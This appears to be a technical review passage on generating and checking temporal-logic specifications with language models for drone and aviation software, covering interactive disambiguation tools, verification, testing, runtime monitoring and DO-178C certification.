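nl2spec, a tool by Cosler and colleagues, breaks the formula into pieces. Its web interface shows each piece beside the words it translates, with a confidence score and a menu of alternatives. The user can edit, delete or add these pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again with the corrected pairs in its prompt. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool first produced `G(a ∧ b)`, which requires both to hold all the time. Changing the piece for "b holds as well" to `→ b` corrected the whole formula.

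Edits like this raised the number of correct translations from 16 to 31 of the 36 test sentences, with at most three rounds per sentence. A person still had to write the formula for the other five, such as "Once a happened, b won't happen again". The team made the edits itself and already knew what each sentence was meant to say. The result therefore shows how quickly someone can correct a formula with the interface when they know what it should mean, but not whether users would notice a wrong formula.

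People who compare formulas by eye may also worry about differences that don't exist. The main example of ambiguity in the nl2spec paper is "a holds until b holds or always a holds", which a reader can bracket in two ways:

`(a U b) ∨ G a`

`a U (b ∨ G a)`

The two formulas are equivalent, because if *a* holds up to some moment and always holds from then on, it always holds. A program searching for a trace on which they differ would find none, so nobody would have to choose between them.

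*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* describes two further aids for people who don't know the logic. The models write a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to a part of the formula, and a program called ltl2timeline draws the formula as a timeline.

### Judging examples

A trace is a single behaviour, so the person judging it doesn't have to imagine all the others. Greenman and colleagues also asked their participants whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. The misconceptions they identified amounted to 12 percent of answers for the 2021 students, 3 percent for the researchers and 14 percent for the 2022 students. These figures are lower than the error rates for translating formulas into English, but they exclude errors that the team could not trace to a misconception. A tool can make the task even easier by hiding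 the formula and asking only whether the trace fits the requirement.

Who chooses the examples matters. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) repeated the game experiment with 55 people, who could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Some participants had to draw example routes before they answered. They needed three winning routes that satisfied the specification to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. One group also had a program that rejected routes that broke the specification.

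Participants were 62 percent accurate without drawing routes, 66 percent when they drew them and 67 percent when they also got the program's feedback. These differences were not statistically significant, and the participants who drew routes took about twice as long. Finding three winning routes proves little, because a formula can allow thousands of routes and only a few of them may lose. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and looking for a way the formula would allow it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such edge cases and show them to the reviewer.

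Lahiri describes TiCoder, which works on ordinary programs and chooses the examples itself. A language model writes several versions of a function, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which they give different results. It shows the user these inputs and results as tests to approve or reject. For example, if the user wants a function that finds the shared elements of two lists, rejecting [2, 2] as the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] establishes that the result should contain no repeats.

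In a trial with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. The approved tests could also be used to check later versions of the code. The trial was small, and a pair of lists is easier to judge than a flight. Still, it involved real users, and the gain was far larger than the gain from having people invent their own examples.

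Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, had already applied the idea to temporal logic. In their tool, LTLTalk, the user types a command for a simulated robot and demonstrates it once. For "take one red item from (7,4)", the tool produced four candidate specifications: pick one red item there, pick one item of any colour, pick every red item, and cross a wet tile before picking every red item.

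LTLTalk then showed the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejected this, which eliminated the candidate with "any colour". Next, it showed the robot staying on dry tiles and taking one of two red items. The user accepted this, which eliminated both candidates with "every". Most tasks needed fewer than four such questions.

Each of these behaviours is a distinguishing trace, meaning a trace that one candidate allows and another forbids. To find one, LTLTalk takes the two likeliest candidates, φ1 and φ2, and searches for a trace that satisfies exactly one of them:

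`(φ1 ∧ ¬φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ2)`

Each answer from the user rules out at least one candidate, so choosing among n candidates takes at most n − 1 questions. That is fine for four candidates, but a language model can produce hundreds.

### How ARTEMIS chooses its questions

ARTEMIS reduces both the number of questions and the amount of detail in each trace. It starts from the tree that its translation step produces, in which each fragment of the sentence has a list of candidate phrases. The user first confirms that the fragments together preserve the whole requirement. If the words about the pilot not being in control are missing from the autopilot tree, for example, the user rejects it and the tool builds another. ARTEMIS then handles each fragment in four steps:

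1. Derive a small formula for each candidate phrase, using only the variables in that fragment.
2. Find a trace that about half of the small formulas allow and the rest forbid.
3. Ask the user whether the trace fits the words of the fragment.
4. Discard every candidate that disagrees with the answer, and repeat until no trace separates the ones that remain.

The phrase "at the next point pullup", which stands for the fragment "shall latch an autopilot pullup", becomes the formula `X pullup`. Mendoza and colleagues call such a formula a proxy. It can stand in for the full requirement only if, in some situation, both require exactly the same thing. If the autopilot never fails and the readings exceed the limits only in the first state, `G(¬fail ∧ limit → X pullup)` requires a pull-up in the second state and nothing else, which is what `X pullup` means. The engineer can therefore judge a trace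 with one variable instead of five.

Four timings are enough to show how the halving works. The traces below start when the readings exceed the limits and show whether the pull-up is on or off in each state. The pull-up stays off after the last state shown in each trace.

| Timing | Small formula | off, on, off | on, off, off | off, off, on, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediately | `pullup` | forbids | allows | forbids |
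| at the next point | `X pullup` | allows | forbids | forbids |
| eventually | `F pullup` | allows | allows | allows |
| always | `G pullup` | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The tool first shows "off, on, off". If the engineer accepts it, "at the next point" and "eventually" remain possible, and the last trace distinguishes them. If the engineer rejects it, "on, off, off" distinguishes the other two. Either way, two questions are enough, while pairwise comparison may need three.

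The real fragment has nine candidate timings. In the published example, ARTEMIS identifies "at the next point" in three questions, while pairwise comparison may need eight. Three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations, so some of the nine candidates must take a fourth question.

Some sets of candidates cannot be halved. For example, nine candidates might require a drone to begin landing exactly one to nine seconds after it loses its link, with a different whole number of seconds for each. Any trace fits at most one of them, so each "no" removes a single candidate and the engineer may have to answer eight questions, as with pairwise comparison. Mendoza and colleagues mention this kind of case, but show that for nearly all large sets the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That argument counts every possible set equally, but a model's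 readings of one sentence are closely related, so they may not behave like most sets. The better evidence is that the number of questions also grew logarithmically in their tests.

### How many questions it took

The team compared ARTEMIS with LTLTalk's method on the 218 requirements they had used to test translation. For each requirement, Gemini 2.5 Flash generated candidates until it produced a plausible one, up to a limit of 1,000. Both methods received the same candidates.

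| Measure | ARTEMIS | LTLTalk's method |
|---|---|---|
| Most traces for one requirement | 11 | 93 |
| Average length of a trace, in states | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Average time to generate traces | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Longest time to generate traces | 41 minutes | 5 minutes |

On average, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces, a much smaller advantage than the maximum figures. With only a few candidates, comparing pairs is nearly as quick as halving. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.52 times fewer traces. Its traces also contained 1.4 times fewer variables on average, which should make each one easier to judge. The trace count excludes the time spent checking the fragments, which the team considers negligible.

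### What the answers leave open

A program answered these questions in place of a person, accepting or rejecting each trace according to a formula that an expert had written. This ruled out the mistakes a person might make by misreading a trace or getting tired. If a real user gives one wrong answer, the method permanently discards the right candidate.

Suppose an engineer misjudges 3 percent of traces, the rate of identified misconceptions among the researchers in *Little Tricky Logic*, and the errors are independent. A series of 11 questions would then contain at least one error 28 percent of the time, and a series of 93 would contain one 94 percent of the time. Asking fewer questions therefore lowers the risk of an error as well as saving time. A second engineer could answer the same questions independently, and any disagreement would reveal either an error or a difference in how the two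 read the requirement.

Newer methods have not closed this gap. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (November 2026) also relies on a teacher who labels traces and answers questions in plain language, but leaves testing with human users and mistaken labels to future work. The language models that judge traces in Saha and colleagues' method cannot replace that teacher, because they cannot determine from the text which of several plausible readings the engineer meant.

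The test also guaranteed that a right answer was on the list. Gemini never produced a plausible formula for 14.22 percent of the requirements, so the team added the experts' formulas. An engineer with a new requirement has no such formulas to add, and can't tell from the questions that the right one is missing. At least one remaining candidate allows each distinguishing trace and at least one rules it out, so some candidate is left whichever answer the engineer gives.

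Suppose an engineer choosing among the four timings in the table takes "latch" to mean that the pull-up starts in the second state and then stays on. The engineer rejects "off, on, off" and "on, off, off" because the pull-up stops in both, which leaves only `G pullup`. That formula also requires a pull-up in the first state, so it forbids the behaviour the engineer wants. The engineer judged both traces correctly, but none of the four candidates matched the intended meaning. The tool could catch this by continuing after one candidate remains and showing traces that the final formula only just allows or forbids. The trace "off, on, on", with the pull-up staying on, would expose the mistake.

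The wording of the question also matters. ARTEMIS has users judge whether a trace fits the text of the requirement, which may differ from what the operators need. Under the landing requirement as written, an operator must reject a flight that continues after a two-second loss of the link, but might well accept it if asked whether the flight was acceptable. That answer helps only if one of the candidate specifications contains an exception for a restored link.

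A trace also shows only the variables that appear in the candidates. If those variables are `lost` and `landing`, an operator sees a drone that lands on time but not the crowd underneath it, and so has no reason to object. If the extraction step missed the landing rule, the operator never gets a question about it.

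## What happens when a generated specification is put to use

After a formula passes review, engineers give it to a model checker, a fuzzer or a runtime monitor. These tools can still expose an error that reviewers missed, but this depends largely on whether the formula is too strong or too weak. Suppose the deadline in the landing requirement is wrong and should be 30 seconds, which the drone's software may or may not meet.

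| Use | Formula with 3 seconds (too strong) | Formula with 300 seconds (too weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A counterexample in which the drone begins landing after 10 seconds | "Verified", even if the drone can take four minutes |
| Fuzzing | Alarms on correct flights | No alarm when the drone flies on for four minutes |
| Monitoring | A warning or emergency action during a correct flight | No warning |

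An engineer who receives the counterexample will soon find the wrong number, but nobody has a similar reason to look into a result of "verified". Engineers also loosen formulas that raise false alarms, because the alarms are a nuisance (the formulas that RVSPEC replaced raised 4,790 of them in an hour), while nothing comparable prompts them to tighten a formula that is too weak.

But false alarms can cause harm in flight. A monitor that forces a landing three seconds after every lost link could bring a drone down on a road.

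### Verification: what SpecVerify's 46.5 percent means

*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecVerify, a tool that generates specifications and checks code against them. SpecVerify gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet an English requirement and the system's C code. The model first writes a structured description with a precondition and a postcondition, using the program's own variable names. It then turns this description into assertions, conditions placed in the code that must hold whenever the program reaches them. If a requirement refers to earlier events or counts them, the model adds variables to keep track of them. Finally, ESBMC, a bounded model checker, searches the program's executions up to a fixed number of steps for one that breaks an assertion.

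The team used ten aerospace control problems from Lockheed Martin, nine of which could be converted to C, in programs of 41 to 251 lines. The nine include a monitor for three redundant sensors, a simplified autopilot and a guidance algorithm for drones, and they have 58 requirements in total. NASA researchers had already worked through the set with FRET and CoCoSim. With these tools, an engineer rewrites each requirement in FRETish and matches its terms to the system's variables by hand. CoCoSim then attaches the resulting conditions to a block diagram of the system, and a solver checks them. The comparison also includes SLDV, a commercial verifier for block diagrams.

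SpecVerify's published "verification accuracy" is 46.5 percent, the same as CoCoSim's. This is the share of requirements, 27 of 58, that the tool either proved or refuted with a counterexample. It does not measure how many requirements the systems meet or how many the model translated correctly. The team's baseline lists 12 requirements that hold, 17 that fail and 29 that remain undecided, mainly because the calculations are too complex, so a tool that settled every requirement with a known answer would score only 50 percent.

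| | CoCoSim | SLDV | Claude and ESBMC | ChatGPT and ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements stated as properties | 54 | 54 | 58 | 35 |
| Requirements settled | 27 | 21 | 27 | 15 |
| Settled, without the autopilot | 14 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 14 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| False positives | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| False negatives | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues mark the 13 requirements of the simplified autopilot as training cases, and every tool settled all of them. SpecVerify and CoCoSim each settled 31 percent of the remaining requirements.

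The paper doesn't define "false positive", which usually means a false alarm. CoCoSim has two false positives, the same as the number of faults that only SpecVerify found, so they may instead be cases where CoCoSim wrongly reported "verified". For false negatives, the table shows a difference of four between the two tools, while the paper's conclusion gives six.

The team compared Claude's properties with NASA's by hand to separate the model's errors from the tools'. Forty-six of the 58 were logically equivalent. Another four had no NASA counterpart, because NASA's researchers could not express those requirements in LTL. The remaining eight include two requirements whose assertions Claude had swapped, two misunderstandings and two missing assumptions. One misunderstanding came from the document, which defines a sensor error as any difference between the signals. The code instead takes a majority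 vote and treats the signal that disagrees with the other two as faulty.

In one case, Claude left out the assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero, which NASA's researchers had added although the document does not state it. Without that assumption, a model checker may test the case of a weightless aircraft and raise a false alarm, which an engineer would recognize at once. An unjustified assumption would be worse, because it removes cases from the check without any visible sign.

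Most of the unsettled requirements stayed that way because ESBMC ran out of time or had too many states to search, not because of the translation. CoCoSim's six false negatives came from approximating sines and cosines. CoCoSim also missed a fault in the sensor monitor, which picks the middle of three readings by choosing the one nearest their average. If one reading is around 10^24, rounding makes the two small ones look equally far from the average, and the program can pick the wrong one. CoCoSim missed this because it calculated with exact fractions, while ESBMC reproduced the computer's rounding. A corrupted signal might produce such a reading, though a working sensor would not, and the monitor exists to handle corrupted signals.

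A false "verified" result can go unnoticed for years, as one did after a human error in NASA's study, published in 2020. Someone had connected part of one property to a constant 0 instead of to an operation that adds 1, so the check ignored inputs above 50. The error triggered no warning, and Wang and colleagues reported it five years later, after comparing the two sets of results.

ChatGPT did much worse than Claude. Its assertions for 23 requirements were unusable, often because they did not compile or named the wrong variables. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, failed every task. These models date from 2024, and newer ones make few syntax errors, so the ranking is of little use today. A more lasting weakness is that SpecVerify's model is given the code while it writes the assertions and may copy a fault from it. An engineer who read the structured description might notice the fault, but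 nobody reviews the description in the automated version.

### Testing: timed automata built from flight software

*RVAT*, an open-source framework for testing the flight software ArduPilot and PX4, includes the running time of the real software in its tests. A language model extracts properties from the manuals, and a program groups similar ones. For each property, RVAT searches the source code for the variables involved and extracts the functions that affect them. Engineers then run the flight software on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, connected to a simulator. They record the inputs to these functions, the contents of memory and the time each block of code takes. KLEE, a tool that finds inputs that take a program down different paths, adds more test inputs.

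RVAT builds a timed automaton from all this, which is a state machine with clocks that it can reset and compare with numbers. UPPAAL, the verification tool that Tagliaferro and colleagues also used, searches the automaton for a run that breaks the property. For the landing requirement, losing the link would reset a clock, and the property would fail if the clock passed 30 before the drone began to land. Because the automaton includes measured running times, UPPAAL could find a run in which a slow processor issues the landing command too late.

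Each of these steps can also hide a fault. Suppose another part of the software can cancel a landing, and RVAT omits that part when selecting functions. No run of the automaton then contains a cancelled landing, so the property passes. An engineer must also choose a suitable test flight and match the property's terms to program variables. If a mistake in either step produces a counterexample, someone can replay it in the simulator and see that it is spurious, but if the property passes, there is no counterexample to replay. The project's README describes the procedure but doesn't report how many of the extracted properties are correct.

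### Monitoring: from English to running code

A monitor must judge a flight from the states it has received so far. Past-time LTL suits this task because its operators refer to the past: `O p` ("once") means that p is true now or was true earlier, and `H p` ("historically") means that p has been true in every state up to now. The rule that the motors stay off until the pre-flight check passes becomes

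`H(motors_on → O check_passed)`

A drone that fails its check and stays on the ground forever satisfies this formula, whereas it violates the version with "until".

*End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) uses GPT-4 for every step from the English sentence to a working monitor. The model replaces phrases with variables, translates the sentence into past-time LTL and splits the formula into its parts. It then writes a Python program that stores the current and previous value of each part. For example, `O check_passed` is true if the check passes now or if the stored value was true one step earlier, so the program doesn't have to keep the whole flight in memory. The prompt supplies these update rules, which come from a classic algorithm.

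GPT-4 correctly translated 28 of 30 sentences adapted from the nl2spec test, compared with 14 for Gemini and 13 for GPT-3.5. For 15 of the sentences, the researchers ran the whole process and compared each resulting monitor with a conventional tool on 1,000 random traces. They report that 94.34 percent of the monitors were correct, but 15 monitors cannot produce that percentage. The nearest possible result is 14 correct monitors, or 93.3 percent.

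GPT-4 also tested its own monitors. It wrote one trace that should satisfy the English sentence and one that should violate it, then ran the monitor on both. The test gave the right result in 11 of the 15 cases and rejected a correct monitor in the other four. Faulty traces probably caused these rejections, because in an earlier trial 12 of 90 traces meant to satisfy a sentence did not. A false rejection only means that another attempt is needed. No faulty monitor passed the test, but probably only one was faulty, and two short traces would miss many errors, such as a slightly wrong deadline.

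NASA's Copilot, unrelated to the AI assistants of that name, involves no language model. An engineer writes the monitor in a specialized language, and a compiler translates it into C. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code behaves as the specification requires. The proof has three parts:

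1. The specification and the C code start with the same stored values.
2. If their values match before a step, they match after it.
3. Both raise the same alarms, with the same data, at every step.

Together these cover every possible sequence of inputs, which 1,000 random traces cannot do. The tool also exposed faults in the compiler. For example, the function that gives a number's sign returned 1 for zero in the C code, although the specification language defines the result as 0. The proof still relies on some software that has not been proved correct, including the standard compiler that turns C into machine code.

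Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown with these monitors. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The team supplied the proof and tests of memory use, running time and crashes to justify the flights.

Scott and colleagues distinguish verifying a monitor, which their tool does, from validating it, which means showing that it enforces the intended property. Another of their monitors warns when two aircraft come too close. Its distance and time limits are inputs, and the proof holds for any values. If an operator set the horizontal distance limit to zero, the monitor would warn only of an exact collision course, even though the C code would still be provably correct.

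A team could combine the two approaches by having a language model draft the Copilot specification and the compiler generate the code. People would still have to check the draft, but the code would come with a proof, which Cohen and Peled's Python monitors lack.

### Judging behaviour without a formula

Some researchers don't use a formula at all. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read the code of ArduPilot and PX4 and suggest ways a drone might misbehave. A program first collects the functions that each ground-station command affects, because these are scattered across millions of lines. In a small trial, GPT-5.4 found one PX4 fault in all three attempts when given a hand-made extract of this kind, but in none when given the complete source files.

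Each suggestion contains a prediction, for example that the drone will keep flying after a pause command. GPT-5.4 writes a test for the prediction, and the drone flies the test in a simulator. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, then checks the flight log to see whether the prediction came true, so the prediction replaces the formula as the test oracle.

GPT-5.4 made 428 suggestions. The system discarded 235 because they depended on hardware that the simulator lacks, such as cameras and winches, and tested the other 193. The second model rejected 46 and reported 147. Two experts reviewed these and dismissed 40. After they merged duplicates, 105 previously unknown faults remained.

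In one of these faults, PX4 accepts a new no-fly zone without reliably rechecking the mission it has already loaded, so the drone may fly into the zone. In another, PX4 can switch its displayed mode to "Hold" after a pause command while the drone continues to the next waypoint. More than half of the faults (57) concern badly handled input, such as a circular boundary with a negative radius.

Nobody had to write a property in advance to find these faults, whereas PGFuzz depends on formulas written by experts. But three of the five faults that Liang and colleagues describe in most detail send the drone into a no-fly zone, which breaks the simple rule `G ¬nofly`. For these faults, finding the sequence of commands that leads there was harder than writing the rule. Testers could use a language model to propose such sequences and a formula to check the resulting flights.

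The formula would be a more reliable judge than the log-reading model. In a separate test on 50 logs, the model recognized 19 of 25 faulty flights and raised 3 false alarms on 25 normal ones. Even this result may be too favourable, because the faulty logs came from faults that the system had already reported, so the model missed six that it had recognized before. In the main run, it also accepted 40 suggestions that the experts dismissed, and it rejected 46 others. The experts did not review the rejected suggestions, some of which may have been real faults. At most 86 of the tested suggestions were therefore wrong, which puts the model's false alarm rate at about 47 percent or higher, compared with 12 percent on the 50 logs.

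Without formulas, developers also have no lasting statement of what the drone must do. Checking a formula against the same trace always produces the same result, and a model checker can sometimes prove that the formula holds for every run of a model. A list of 105 faults provides no such assurance about the rest of the software. Developers could recover part of the benefit by writing a formula for each confirmed fault, such as one that limits how long the drone can take to stop after a pause command, and testing every later version against it.

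Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025), in *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, went further and replaced the prover with a language model. They gave GPT-5 a smart contract and a property in English and asked whether the property holds. Their 667 tasks came from five contracts, each in several versions with deliberate changes, and about half of the properties were false. GPT-5 answered 92 percent correctly and GPT-4 answered 63 percent correctly.

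Certora's language could express only 494 of the tasks. On those, its prover was right in 77 percent of the cases it decided, and GPT-5 was right in 91 percent. The prover classified 58 false properties as verified, compared with 24 for GPT-5. Provers can make such errors because they simplify how contracts behave, and the researchers also had to write the formal properties themselves. GPT-5 did equally well on the tasks that Certora's language cannot express, such as checking whether a user can always find a way to withdraw money.

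Still, GPT-5 classified 32 of the 341 false properties as true, about one in eleven. A programmer can check a rejection by running the sequence of transactions that GPT-5 describes as breaking the property, but GPT-5 supports an acceptance only with an argument in English, which no program can check. Its mistakes were also hard to predict. They often involved transfers of money or contracts that destroy themselves, but it handled the same features correctly most of the time.

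GPT-5 was most useful as a second opinion. Bartoletti and colleagues gave it the 72 English properties from two published Certora audits. In 12 cases, its answer differed from Certora's because the English description did not match the formula. Some formulas contained assumptions missing from the description, and others had "less than or equal" where the description had "less than". In another six, the auditors had run the prover on a modified contract without mentioning it in the report. Someone who read only the report would have thought the prover had proved something it had not.

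### What certification requires

Aviation rules already cover the step from English to logic. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration recognizes in *AC 20-115D* and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recognizes in *AMC 20-115D*. Both documents also recognize DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, and DO-330, which deals with software tools.

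Under DO-178C, developers must show that their requirements are accurate, consistent and verifiable, and must trace each one to the code and tests that fulfil it. Its supplement DO-333 adds that anyone who translates a requirement into formal notation must show, by review or analysis, that the formula is a conservative representation of the original, meaning that it forbids everything the original forbids and possibly more. A formula that causes false alarms is therefore acceptable, but one that could let a system pass verification while violating the original requirement is not.

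Zrelli (2025), in *Enhancing DO-178C Compliance in Safety-Critical Software*, trained language models to translate requirements into temporal logic for drone certification and measured how often their formulas matched the reference formulas. A high average score can show that a translator saves work, but someone still has to review the formula for every requirement.

The rules for tools lead to the same result. Developers must demonstrate a tool's reliability, or "qualify" it, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A language model that drafts formulas needs no qualification as long as engineers verify every draft, but a team that skipped this review would have to qualify the model. The same would apply to a model that decides whether a property holds, if nothing else checked its answers.

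Nobody has settled how to qualify a language model that writes specifications. In *AI-Based Tooling*, slides from an industry workshop in June, Charrier (2026) asks whether an AI tool could earn certification credit without human involvement, given that its results are probabilistic. Charrier also suggests using AI to write requirements from existing code, which risks copying the code's faults into the requirements.

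Recent statements from regulators mostly concern uses of AI other than writing specifications. FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy, ending in March 2026, for the agency's own employees and contractors. AIN (2025) reported that the policy barred them from citing generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. The policy did not cover documents that manufacturers submit. A language model that helps an engineer write a formula is not part of the aircraft, whereas EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a standard in development, ED-324, for AI built into aircraft and ground equipment. A 2026 paper by EASA similarly concerns evidence that an AI-based system works safely.

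The closest official guidance is the FAA's more general roadmap for AI safety assurance, which recommends working within existing safety requirements, treating AI as a tool and assigning responsibility clearly. According to *BWB and AI*, a 2026 article by the consultancy JDA Solutions, no FAA rule or circular yet covers AI-generated aircraft designs, and the agency would probably hold them to the existing requirements. On that reading, a formula written by a language model needs the same evidence as one written by hand, and the company that submits it is responsible for any error.
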